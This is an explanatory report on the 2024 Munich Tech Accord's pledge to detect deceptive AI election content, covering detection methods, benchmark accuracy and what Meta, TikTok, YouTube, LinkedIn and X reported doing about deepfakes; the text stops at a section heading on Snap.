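# The Munich Tech Accord's pledge to detect deceptive AI election content on platforms

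## What the companies promised and how AI content can be detected

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement that technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. In the third of its eight commitments, the companies pledged to seek to detect deceptive AI-made audio, video and images about elections on the services where people post and watch them.

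More than 40 countries, home to over four billion people, were due to hold elections in 2024, and AI fakes had already reached some voters. In January, robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, fake recordings impersonated a liberal candidate discussing plans to raise beer prices and rig the vote. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported for the Associated Press that executives from eight companies (Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok) presented the accord in Munich and that twelve more companies signed it. One of the twelve was X, a surprise because Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

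The number of signatories later grew to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's page *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Most of them make AI models, chips or software and do not run a large service where the public can post videos. The Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024) explains that the commitments apply only where they are relevant to what a company offers. So in practice, Commitment 3 applies to a handful of firms: Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), TikTok, LinkedIn, Snap and X.

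### The wording of Commitment 3

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) gives the full text. In the third commitment, almost every phrase limits what the companies promised.

The companies committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive AI election content, so a platform that searched hard but missed most fakes would have kept its promise. A platform that searched half-heartedly arguably would have too, because the accord sets no minimum level of effort.

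The detection pledge applies only to content "hosted on our online distribution platforms". Each company is responsible for posts on its own service, and the accord's scope clause further limits this to large social or publishing platforms. Other commitments cover what a company's AI tools produce.

The content also has to be "intended for public distribution", which excludes private messages, although the accord does not mention them explicitly. The phrase would also have excluded the Biden robocalls, which went to people's telephones.

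Finally, the pledge covers only content that "could be mistaken as real". This excludes cartoons and obvious jokes, but the companies did not specify whether the content must be able to fool a careful viewer or only someone scrolling past.

The accord then says the effort "might include" detection technology, reading the identifiers that AI companies attach to their output, content moderation services, letting creators disclose their use of AI, "and/or" giving the public a way to report suspected fakes. The words "might" and "and/or" make every item optional. On the loosest reading, a service that only lets users report suspected fakes has done something on the list.

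The accord defines deceptive AI election content as convincing AI-made audio, video or images that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. An AI image of an invented crowd stuffing ballot boxes, with no recognisable official in it, may well fit neither category. The definition does not cover AI-written text or "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing, although the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can do the same harm. The accord also excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

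To find an item that fits this definition, a platform has to establish that AI made it, that it is deceptive, and that it concerns an election in one of the listed ways. Detection technology mostly helps with the first of these.

Commitment 4 covers what platforms do with deceptive AI election content after they detect it. The companies would seek to "appropriately address" it, which might include publishing policies or adding context, and would take care to protect satire, art, documentary and political expression. They did not promise to remove anything. Because this response is separate from detection, a count of labels or removals in the companies' later reports would not show how many fakes the platforms missed.

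The companies committed to all these steps "through 2024". The accord sets no other deadline and includes no metrics, audits or penalties. The closest it comes to a check is Commitment 6, a promise of transparency that a company could meet by publishing its policies. Outside groups later graded compliance using criteria they had to devise themselves.

### Reactions at signing

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the loose wording. He told the Associated Press that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a straitjacket. He also said no one in the industry believed in playing "whack-a-mole" by finding every misleading item one by one. Clegg argued that companies should act together because AI content moves quickly between platforms, so each company's defences depend on the others'.

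Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found the accord's language weaker than one might have expected. Orey credited the companies with a real interest in keeping their tools out of election fraud, and said the center would watch whether they followed through. In *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, from the progressive advocacy group Public Citizen, Lisa Gilbert welcomed the companies' commitment to police themselves but called it "not enough". Gilbert asked them to support pending laws on political deepfakes and to hold back text-to-video tools until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had unveiled such a tool the day before the signing.

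The harshest response came from the media advocacy group Free Press. In *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), the group's lawyer Nora Benavidez argued that companies make vague pledges about democracy every election cycle and then don't fully keep them. Free Press had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped in the year to November 2023, when they also laid off more than 40,000 people in total. Benavidez wanted human reviewers who know the local language because, she argued, automated tools without them would flag the wrong things and miss nuances.

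Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, wrote for the US broadcaster NPR that the accord largely described work already under way. Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content, and Meta had announced labels for AI images a week earlier. Labelling of AI audio and video was further behind, even though the fakes that had caused alarm in New Hampshire and Slovakia were both audio.

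Clegg's defence is more convincing for Commitment 4 than for Commitment 3. Companies can reasonably differ over whether to remove a fake, label it or leave it alone, but differing content policies seem a weaker reason not to agree on how to measure the share of fakes they find.

### The means of detection

The methods on the accord's list work in quite different ways, and the platforms went on to choose different ones.

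**Provenance data** is machine-readable information attached to a file about its origin and editing. The best-known form is Content Credentials, which follow an open standard from the industry coalition C2PA. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. An AI tool writes a record of how it made an image, signs it cryptographically and attaches it to the file. Software that receives the file reads the record and checks the signature, which becomes invalid if anyone has tampered with the information. A platform can then show a label. The check confirms who signed the record and that it is intact, but does not prove that the content is true.

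C2PA data is stored in an image's metadata, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the image to a website that strips metadata. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, collected 2,000 images from X that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had generated and found no C2PA data on them, because X strips metadata at upload. X may have been able to read the data before removing it, but if someone saves one of these images from X and posts it elsewhere, the next platform receives it without the data.

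**Watermarks.** A watermark is part of the content itself. For an invisible watermark, an encoder changes the image or sound very slightly as the AI tool produces it, and a matching decoder can recover the signal even after some later edits. Ali ran 200 of the GPT-Image-2 images through OpenAI's checker for SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed. The checker found the mark in 36 of them (18 per cent) and in none of 200 genuine photographs. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April 2026 had the mark, compared with 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI had apparently just begun to add it, which explains much of the low overall rate.

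Provenance data and watermarks work only if the maker of the AI tool takes part. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, note that the open video generators they used, which anyone can download and run, carry no mark a detector could rely on. In one open image generator, a user can switch off the watermark by editing one line of code. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, conclude that a detector that examines the content itself is the only option for unmarked content.

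With **creator disclosure**, the uploader ticks a box to say that a post contains AI-made material. This helps platforms set aside a lot of harmless AI content from honest users. It is almost useless against the threat the accord describes as "intentional and undisclosed", because someone who wants voters to believe a fake will not tick the box.

**User reports and moderation services.** A report arrives only after people have seen the item and one of them has become suspicious. The accord doesn't define "moderation services", which can mean hired reviewers or outside vendors. People can judge deception and context, which software does poorly, but they have trouble identifying recent fake videos by eye alone. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched five-second silent clips of a person speaking. They recognised 52.6%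 of the fakes and mistook about a quarter of the real clips for fakes. Trained analysts do better, mainly by tracing a clip back to its source, which takes time.

A classifier is a model that has learned from examples of real and AI-made content and gives each new item a score. The platform picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine posts. Classifiers need no cooperation from the toolmaker or the uploader, so they are the main defense against someone determined to deceive. They fail on fakes that differ from the examples they learned from.

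### How well classifiers do on real fakes

The test closest in date to the accord is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service that also signed the accord. It uses items that social media users and users of the service flagged during 2024 as possibly manipulated, including posts on X that had drawn a Community Note (context written by other users). After filtering, the dataset contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items real or fake by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI, and dropped any they could not classify.

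The study's main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC of freely available detectors, which had been close to 1 on older academic tests, fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, but none of the 22 tested reached 90% accuracy, the study's low-end estimate for trained analysts. Recall in the table is the share of the fakes that the detector found.

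| Medium | Best open-source AUC, untuned | Best commercial AUC | Accuracy of that commercial detector | Its recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.79 | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.93 | 89% | 84% |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.90 | 82% | 71% |

The audio row probably overstates the detectors' accuracy. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels partly reflect the output of the tools being tested. But people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, which makes the collection harder to classify than an ordinary day's uploads and would lower the detectors' scores.

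Results on political material are similar. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, mostly American. The best commercial tools did well on images, with AUCs around 0.96. On video, all three commercial tools tested were less accurate than a program that labeled everything fake.

Results from 2026 show some progress, though deepfakes keep changing. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector made by their own company, BitMind, on Deepfake-Eval-2024. It got an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, slightly above the best commercial scores of 2024. They also report that when the threshold is set so that only 1% of real items are wrongly flagged, the detector finds 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos.

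Newer fakes are even harder to detect. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors on speaking clips from seven recent video generators and found AUCs of 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an older collection. Old training data caused much of the problem. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, it scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, although retraining it on a different generator brought almost no gain. Cakiroglu and colleagues found the same weakness with invented politicians. Published detectors scored at most 0.78 and flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of genuine political footage, against a target of 5%, while the researchers' own detector scored 0.94. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) argues that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching gain on the deepfakes that matter, a criticism that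 still seems fair for video.

None of these studies tested the classifiers that Meta, Google or TikTok run internally. Those companies can see the original upload and the history of the account that posted it, which may help them considerably. The published figures are only a guide to what was feasible.

### Why a good detector is not enough

Even a detector much better than these can produce mostly false alarms, because deceptive AI election content is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 100 million uploads, of which 10,000 are deceptive AI election content, and that its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,990,000 uploads, which adds 999,900 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly one million flagged uploads are deceptive AI election content.

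For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. With BitMind's published figures for video, the platform would face the same million false alarms and find about 2,400 fakes. Even a flawless test for AI-made content would not solve the problem, because it would flag every harmless AI clip on the service along with faked clips of candidates. A platform therefore has to narrow the search, for instance to posts about elections that are spreading fast, and have people review the results, so Benavidez's point about staffing applies here too.

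Rarity also makes recall hard to measure, because a platform knows how many fakes it caught but not how many it missed. The only direct way to find out is to have people check a sample of all uploads. If one item in 10,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 100,000 uploads would contain about ten. A company could do better by sampling more heavily among political posts with large audiences, but it would learn less about the rest.

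## Meta, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn: what they reported and what was found

On 14 May 2024 Mark Warner, the Virginia senator who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, sent the accord's signatories nine questions about their progress. In the sixth, which related directly to Commitment 3, he asked companies with social media platforms what classifiers and other measures they were developing to identify AI content, and how far these depended on help from the makers of AI tools. His office released the replies on 7 August with the statement *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). In September many signatories also posted short updates on the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company* page.

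Meta and Google answered the sixth question by referring to their answers to the first, which dealt mainly with labels and provenance data. TikTok wrote that it was still developing and testing models. Only Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, described a classifier that worked on images from several other companies' generators, and it examined profile photos. None of the four reported an automatic way to label an audio recording made with another company's tool.

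### Meta

Meta (2024) told Warner in June that it labelled posts when its systems found the standard markers that image generators attach to their output, or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. It had begun labelling images from other companies' generators in May. Meta said that makers of video and audio tools had not started adding such markers at the same scale, so for those media it relied on users. They had to disclose any realistic video or audio that they had created or altered digitally, and Meta might penalise them if they didn't.

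An image from a cooperating generator would therefore get a label automatically if its markers survived, but a cloned voice would get one only if the uploader disclosed it or someone else flagged it to Meta. In its September update on the AI Elections Accord page, Meta also said that for content AI had only edited, it was moving the label from the post to a menu, where it would be less visible. This seems poorly suited to elections, since a deceptive picture of a candidate may well be a real photograph with one detail changed.

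Meta called its approach "the cutting edge of what we believe is technically possible right now". It conceded that it could not identify all AI content and that people could remove the markers. Its claim about what was technically possible seems too strong, at least for audio, where the best commercial detector that Chandra and colleagues tested found most of the fakes. Meta could have used such a detector to pick out political recordings for its reviewers. It may have done something like this internally, but it did not tell Warner.

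Nick Clegg openly discussed the weakness of the labels at a Senate hearing on 18 September 2024 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024*, 2025). He said platforms had agreed on common watermarks and metadata, but bad actors such as Russian networks would not add them. Meta's overriding aim, he said, was therefore to break up the networks of fake accounts behind the content. Meta finds these networks by how the accounts behave, so it does not need to know whether AI made their posts. This is a sensible defence against organised foreign campaigns, but it does much less against a genuine account, such as a local activist's or a partisan news outlet's, that posts a single fake.

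Meta's other main safeguard was fact-checking by nearly 100 independent organisations, which worked in more than 60 languages. They could rate a photo, video or recording as "Altered", and Meta then showed that post, and any near-identical copies it detected, to fewer people. Fact-checking works on any medium and on content from any tool, so it was the only part of Meta's system that could reliably deal with an unmarked audio fake. But a fact-checker has to pick out the item first, and an investigation that starts in the last days of a campaign may not finish before people vote.

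Meta's rules for political advertisers were stricter on paper. From January 2024, advertisers had to disclose realistic AI-made or digitally altered content in certain cases, such as when an ad showed a real person saying something they never said. Meta promised to reject ads when it determined that an advertiser had failed to disclose such content, but did not explain how it would find out.

Two campaign groups, Ekō and India Civil Watch International, tested Meta's ad review in May 2024, during India's general election. They submitted 22 ads with AI-manipulated images, based on hate speech and disinformation already circulating in India. Meta approved 14 of them, and the groups withdrew the ads before any could run. The test was small, and because the ads were also inflammatory, it tested Meta's screening for hate speech as much as its ability to detect AI. Still, fakes should be easiest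 to catch in ads, because Meta reviews ads before they run but usually has to find fakes in ordinary posts after they are published.

At the September hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the companies would do about a deepfake attacking a candidate just before an election, if they could show it was fake but not who was behind it. Clegg answered, "We would label it", and added that Meta could also limit its circulation. Within weeks, shortly before the October 2024 parliamentary election in Iraq's Kurdistan Region, a media outlet posted an audio clip on Facebook in which two politicians seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Meta left the clip up without a label. In 2025 the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions, judged the clip likely to be manipulated and ruled that Meta should have labelled it. Meta told the Board that it could automatically identify and label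 only static images, not video or audio.

The Kurdish clip differs from Ossoff's example in that nobody had proved it was fake. This is probably typical of audio that sounds leaked, and a platform that waits for proof will often act too late for the election. Meta's statement to the Board also confirms that the gap it described to Warner in June 2024 remained after the accord expired.

### Meta's 1% figure

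Clegg published Meta's own assessment of the year, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, in December 2024. He reported that during major elections in the US, India, the EU, Brazil and several other places, ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. He concluded that the feared wave of deepfakes had not arrived "in a significant way" and that Meta's existing policies had been enough.

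The figure is a share of the items that fact-checkers rated. For example, if they rated 100,000 posts as misinformation and 900 of these were AI content about politics, the share would be 0.9%. It would be the same whether they had missed another 100 AI fakes or another 100,000, because the calculation excludes posts that nobody checked.

The items that fact-checkers rate are also not a random sample of what is on Facebook and Instagram. Fact-checkers can check only a small fraction of posts, and a convincing fake is less likely to arouse suspicion. Even a fake they do check may not be counted as AI. Meta had told Warner that fact-checkers did not need to establish how an item was made if they could debunk it another way. For example, a fact-checker who shows that a pictured riot never took place can rate the picture without asking whether AI produced it.

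Clegg's "less than 1%" also measures AI content on political and social topics as a share of, apparently, misinformation on every subject, including health hoaxes and celebrity rumours. This makes the share smaller than it would be among political misinformation alone. Clegg gave no absolute numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the figure means dozens of items or thousands.

Clegg's broader conclusion could still be right. Warner, a critic of the companies, said at the September hearing that the massive AI interference people had expected had so far not appeared, particularly in the British and French elections. Journalists and rival campaigns would probably have noticed a fake that reached tens of millions of voters, even if Meta's systems had missed it. The 1% figure is consistent with a year of few famous deepfakes, but it is very weak evidence about smaller ones in local races or in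 languages with few fact-checkers.

Clegg also reported that Meta's own image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the US election. That figure counts requests to Meta's AI tool, not content posted on its platforms. Many of the requests were probably jokes, but they show that plenty of people wanted such images, and anyone Meta refused could try a different generator and upload the result to Facebook.

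### TikTok

TikTok (2024) told Warner in May that it had just become the first video-sharing platform to read Content Credentials, which let it recognise and label AI-made images and videos from some other services. It said it would "soon" do the same for audio-only content. TikTok warned that the number of automatic labels might grow slowly at first, because few other companies were attaching Content Credentials yet. It did not give the number of labels in its letter or its September update.

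TikTok also required creators to label realistic AI content and gave them a tool for doing so, which more than 37 million creators had used since the previous autumn. The company repeated this figure four months later, in September, on the AI Elections Accord page. The figure includes only creators who were willing to disclose their use of AI.

TikTok's rules went further than Meta's. They banned AI content that falsely showed a public figure endorsing a political view or receiving an endorsement, even if the creator had labelled it. They also did not allow paid political advertising. A ban on AI content makes detection more important, because TikTok has to find and remove the videos even when they are honestly labelled.

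To find such videos, TikTok searched continuously for reposts of AI content that it had already removed. This helps because a successful fake tends to reappear on many accounts, and recognising a copy is much easier than judging a new video. TikTok relied partly on people to find the first copy. It worked with 18 fact-checking organisations covering more than 50 languages, gave over 250 expert groups a dedicated reporting channel, and let ordinary users report a video as a deepfake. All it told Warner about classifiers was that it "continues to develop and test models".

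In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories for evidence of their progress. Lisa Hayes (2025), a public policy head at TikTok, replied in January that the company's investment in detection and labelling had "paid off". Over 97% of the videos TikTok removed under its Integrity & Authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024 came down before anyone reported them.

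This is a proactive removal rate, and it can be very high while recall is very low. Let *F* be the number of violating videos that the platform finds and removes by itself, *R* the number it removes after a report, and *M* the number it misses altogether. Then:

- proactive removal rate = *F* / (*F* + *R*)
- recall = *F* / (*F* + *R* + *M*)

The missed videos, *M*, appear only in the formula for recall. Suppose people upload 10,000 deceptive AI election videos. The platform finds 970, users report another 30, and the platform removes those 1,000, leaving 9,000 up. Its proactive removal rate is 97%, but its recall is 9.7%.

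The rate can fall even when voters are better protected. If users in this example reported a further 1,000 fakes and the platform removed those too, only 8,000 would stay up, but the proactive removal rate would fall to 970 out of 2,000, or 48.5%. A platform whose users rarely recognise deepfakes will tend to have a high rate because those users report few of them.

A second problem with Hayes's figure is that it covers every video removed under a broad set of integrity rules, so it is compatible with TikTok's systems finding all of the deceptive AI election videos on the service or none of them. Suppose TikTok removed a million videos under those rules, and 1,000 were deceptive AI videos about elections. A 97% rate leaves 30,000 videos that were removed only after a report, and all 1,000 of the deceptive AI videos could be among them.

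Hayes wrote that TikTok would keep reporting removals of AI content in its online US Election Integrity Hub. These counts are more relevant than the 97% figure because they separate AI content from other violations. They still don't show what share of the fakes TikTok caught, since removals could rise because detection improved or because people uploaded more fakes.

### YouTube and Google

YouTube relied mainly on disclosure by creators. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, told Warner that since mid-March 2024 YouTube had required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. For most videos, YouTube put a label in the expanded description, where few viewers are likely to look. For sensitive subjects, including elections, it also put a more prominent label on the video itself. The prominent label is a real improvement for viewers, but it also depends on disclosure,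 so a video gets neither label if its creator doesn't disclose.

Google reported more about content from its own AI tools. Its SynthID watermark covered images from Gemini and other consumer services, and Google was extending it to text and to video from Veo, its newest video generator. It had also built a classifier to recognise the output of AudioLM, one of its audio models. These measures make Google's tools less attractive for deception, but they would not help YouTube recognise a voice cloned with another company's software or a video from an open model.

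Google named no way to find undisclosed content made with other firms' tools in ordinary YouTube videos. Isakowitz answered Warner's questions about detection tools and internal classifiers with the same sentence, which referred the senator back to the measures above. Content Credentials could have helped with some outside tools, but in September Google was still "actively exploring" how to use them, according to its statement on the AI Elections Accord page. At the hearing that month, 48 days before the US election, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the company would soon begin to use them in ads, search and YouTube.

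Advertising was a partial exception. Google required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that showed realistic people or events. Isakowitz wrote that classifiers and human reviewers checked compliance with this and Google's other ad policies. Some of those classifiers may well have looked for AI-made content, but Isakowitz did not say so or give any results.

YouTube also let outsiders alert it to deceptive content. Anyone could ask it to remove AI content that imitated their face or voice, and YouTube would consider, among other things, whether the video was realistic, was satire or showed a well-known person. Selected organisations could send reports that YouTube reviewed first. It had recently added a Slovak government agency to this group, which made sense after the fake recordings of 2023. These channels are among the methods the accord lists. They work better for prominent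 candidates with staff to watch for fakes than for false information about voting, where there may be no impersonated person to complain.

In January 2025, Google told the Brennan Center that the center already had its latest update on the accord, from September. Google therefore added no account of what YouTube had found during the US election. The Brennan Center still graded Google as having met Commitment 3, which makes more sense given how little the commitment required.

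### LinkedIn and Microsoft

On 15 May 2024, LinkedIn began labelling images and videos that carried Content Credentials. Microsoft (2024) told Warner that the label appeared on any file with the credentials, whether a person or an AI system had made it. Users had to click a small "Cr" icon to learn about the file's origin. The icon alone therefore did not show whether an image was AI-made, and neither did its absence, since most files carry no credentials.

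Microsoft also described LinkedIn's own models for detecting synthetic faces, which distinguish real profile photos from images made with generators including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. This is the four companies' clearest example of detection that needs no help from the toolmaker or the uploader. It is useful on LinkedIn because fake accounts can use invented faces to win people's trust. But profile photos are relatively easy to check, since they usually show a single face looking towards the camera. Microsoft did not report that the models could detect a doctored video of a candidate in someone's feed, and it gave Warner no error rates.

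Microsoft's AI for Good Lab was building a more general detector for images and video. According to Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, the lab trained it on about 200,000 examples of real and AI-made content. Microsoft used the detector to help assess whether abusive content was synthetic. The company had told Warner that it would use such tools "as needed" when reviewing content for violations. That suggests the detector was meant for examining items that had already come to Microsoft's attention, which is easier than searching a whole platform.

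At the September hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought that AI and human judgment together could identify "a great deal" of fake video, but he wanted companies to be almost certain before they acted. Such caution protects genuine political speech, but it requires a high threshold, at which detectors miss more fakes, as BitMind's results for video showed. A company could reduce this conflict by using a low threshold to choose items for human review and a high one for labels or removals.

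Microsoft opened a web portal for reporting content that its software missed. Candidates and election authorities could report deepfakes on its services, and users could report deceptive AI content about how, when or where to vote. People are likely to be unusually reliable when they report fakes of themselves, so the portal could have produced one of the better records of deceptive AI election content in 2024. Microsoft described the portal in its letter to Warner, its September update and its March 2025 report, but did not say in any of them how many reports it had received, how many were correct or how quickly it had responded. It also gave no count in its January 2025 email to the Brennan Center.

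Microsoft did publish numbers for its training sessions, though they are hard to reconcile. In September 2024 it reported more than 4,700 participants so far that year, but in March 2025 it reported just over 4,300 for all of 2024.

In the same March report, Microsoft said it believed the accord's success had contributed to the limited impact of deceptive AI content in that year's European elections. This is possible, especially if safeguards in popular AI tools discouraged casual misuse. But the impact would also have been limited if few people had tried to deceive voters with AI, or if simpler methods had worked just as well. Microsoft reported no deceptive election content that LinkedIn had found and dealt with before it spread, so the report does not show that detection on platforms made a difference.

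## X and Snap: signatories that reported no AI detection in use

Neither X nor Snap told Senator Warner that it was looking for AI-made content. X relied on its users and on general rules against misleading media, and Snap relied on reviewing posts before they reached a large audience. Commitment 3 makes every method of detection optional, so both companies could argue that they had kept it. The Brennan Center later graded each as having "partially met" the commitment. How well these methods protected voters depends on whether people can recognise a deceptive fake without AI-detection tools.

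### X's reply to Warner

Wifredo Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, replied to Warner on 7 June 2024 that X was "exploring product interventions that would help us detect AI-generated content" and was working on a way for users to label their own AI posts. Meta, TikTok and YouTube already had such labels. Fernández did not mention reading provenance data.

X did have a rule against synthetic, manipulated or out-of-context media that might deceive people and lead to harm. Its enforcement team considered whether the media had been significantly altered or fabricated, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm. X could then delete or label the post and lock or suspend the account. X also said it would label any deepfake "debunked by a credible source", which meant someone else had to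 expose the fake first.

X's safety teams watched for networks of manipulative accounts, much as Meta's did. State election officials in the US were to get a direct way to report posts that might break X's rules. These officials can quickly spot a false polling date but are less able to judge whether a leaked recording of a candidate is real.

### Notes that follow an image

Fernández gave most space to Community Notes. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. X shows a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings find it helpful. Community Notes had more than 500,000 contributors in 70 countries. In the first four months of 2024, X showed over 29,000 notes, which people saw more than nine billion times.

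A contributor with a strong record can mark some of these notes as being about the image itself, not just the post. If such a note passes the rating stage, X's software automatically shows it on other posts with the same image, including new ones. X reported that about 3,500 of these media notes were showing on over 331,000 posts, or roughly 95 posts per note.

Fernández did not explain how the software recognises an image. Systems of this kind usually turn each picture into a short numerical fingerprint that changes little when the picture is resized or compressed, then compare the fingerprints of new uploads with those already stored. A match shows that two pictures are the same, but not that either is fake, so a volunteer still has to spot the first copy and other volunteers have to agree. An image generator can produce a new picture of the same invented scene in seconds, and that picture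 will probably have a different fingerprint.

At the time, the feature worked only on posts with a single image. X was still extending it to GIFs, videos and posts with several images, although other passages in the letter describe video matching as already working.

Fernández also argued that notes were fast and effective. In the first days of the Israel-Hamas conflict, the median note appeared five hours after the post, and outside researchers had found that users reposted a post 61% less often once it had a note. But both figures exclude misleading posts that never received a public note.

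### The Kamala Harris voice clone

Seven weeks after the letter, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared an altered version of Kamala Harris's first presidential campaign ad on X. Chris Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, had posted the video on Friday 26 July 2024. ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice* reports that an AI imitation of Harris's voice replaced the original narration and called her a "diversity hire" who didn't know the first thing about running the country. The video kept the "Harris for President" branding and included some genuine clips of her.

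Kohls marked the post as a parody. Musk reposted the video eight hours later with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. According to Quartz, Kohls's post had 14.4 million views when Musk's had almost 130 million, so most views came through a post without Kohls's disclosure.

Some Community Notes contributors proposed labelling Musk's post as manipulated, but no note appeared publicly, and X added no label of its own. By late Sunday Musk had made clear that the video was satire and pinned Kohls's original post to his profile.

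Whether Musk broke X's rule depends on its exception for memes and satire, which applies unless they cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". A New York Times report carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies*, found that the post seemed to break the rule. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, Musk replied that "parody is legal in America" (Jamaica Observer, 2024). His defence was a serious one because the accord also protects satire.

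People who watched the video disagreed about whether it would fool anyone. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the cloned voice was very good but expected that most people would not believe it was Harris. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* called the parody "fairly self-evident". Rob Weissman of Public Citizen was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke. None of them cited a test of how viewers reacted. The script is so damaging to Harris that a person who heard all of it would probably realise she had not approved it, but someone who heard ten seconds while scrolling might not.

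X failed mainly in its response to the fake, which falls under Commitment 4. Kohls had already disclosed it, and users flagged Musk's copy within a weekend. Automatic detection could still have helped. X could have labeled both posts as containing an AI-generated voice, which would have been true whether or not the video was a parody, without waiting for political opponents to agree on a note.

### Two studies of X during the campaign

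The Harris post was an extreme case because of who shared it, but missing notes were common. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group critical of X, studied them in *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims*. It started with X's public data on over a million notes and kept those written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 that contained words about voting. It then selected the 3,192 posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings, and narrowed these to 283 English-language posts about the US elections that made claims independent fact-checkers had rated false or misleading.

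On 209 of the 283 posts (74%), contributors had proposed an accurate note that X was not showing to everyone. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. The researchers counted a note as accurate if it explained the error, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. Only 20 posts displayed a public note, and these posts had about 13 times as many views as the notes, partly because the notes arrived late. One note on a false claim about a medical emergency aboard Joe Biden's plane took nearly 16 hours to appear.

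The sample probably overstates how often notes fail on election posts in general, since posts that attract 150 ratings tend to be contentious. Most of the claims were about stolen elections, illegal voters and unreliable voting machines, not AI, although the group included a post with the Harris voice clone, which had 135 million views by then, as an example of a hidden note. The study covered only posts on which someone had already proposed a note, so it could not measure how many fakes X's users missed.

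In its letter to Warner, X defended its high bar by saying that requiring agreement across viewpoints prevents one-sided notes and makes people trust the ones they see. Fernández cited a study that found notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be 97.5% accurate. This is a good reason to trust the notes that appear. But election fakes often benefit one side, so agreement across viewpoints is hardest to get on the posts where voters most need a note.

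*Synthetic Politics* (2025) measured how common AI-made images were in the US election discussion on X, using 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images collected between July and September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o model classified about 12% of the images as AI-made. Nearly a quarter of the 379,025 users who shared any image had shared at least one of these.

Some of those images were surely genuine. If, for illustration, the model detected 80% of AI images and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones, a measured share of 12% would mean a true share of about 9%. That is still a lot, but not all AI images are deceptive, and the 12% includes memes, fantasy portraits and other pictures that nobody would take for photographs. The study did not cover video, audio or the last weeks of the campaign. Its figure also can't be compared with Meta's "less than 1%" of fact-checked misinformation.

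About 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images. The researchers also identified 128 "superspreaders", who shared many AI images and got many reposts, and 83% of them paid for X Premium. X could therefore have checked much of this material by having people review a fairly small group of accounts.

### Snap's case for ignoring how content was made

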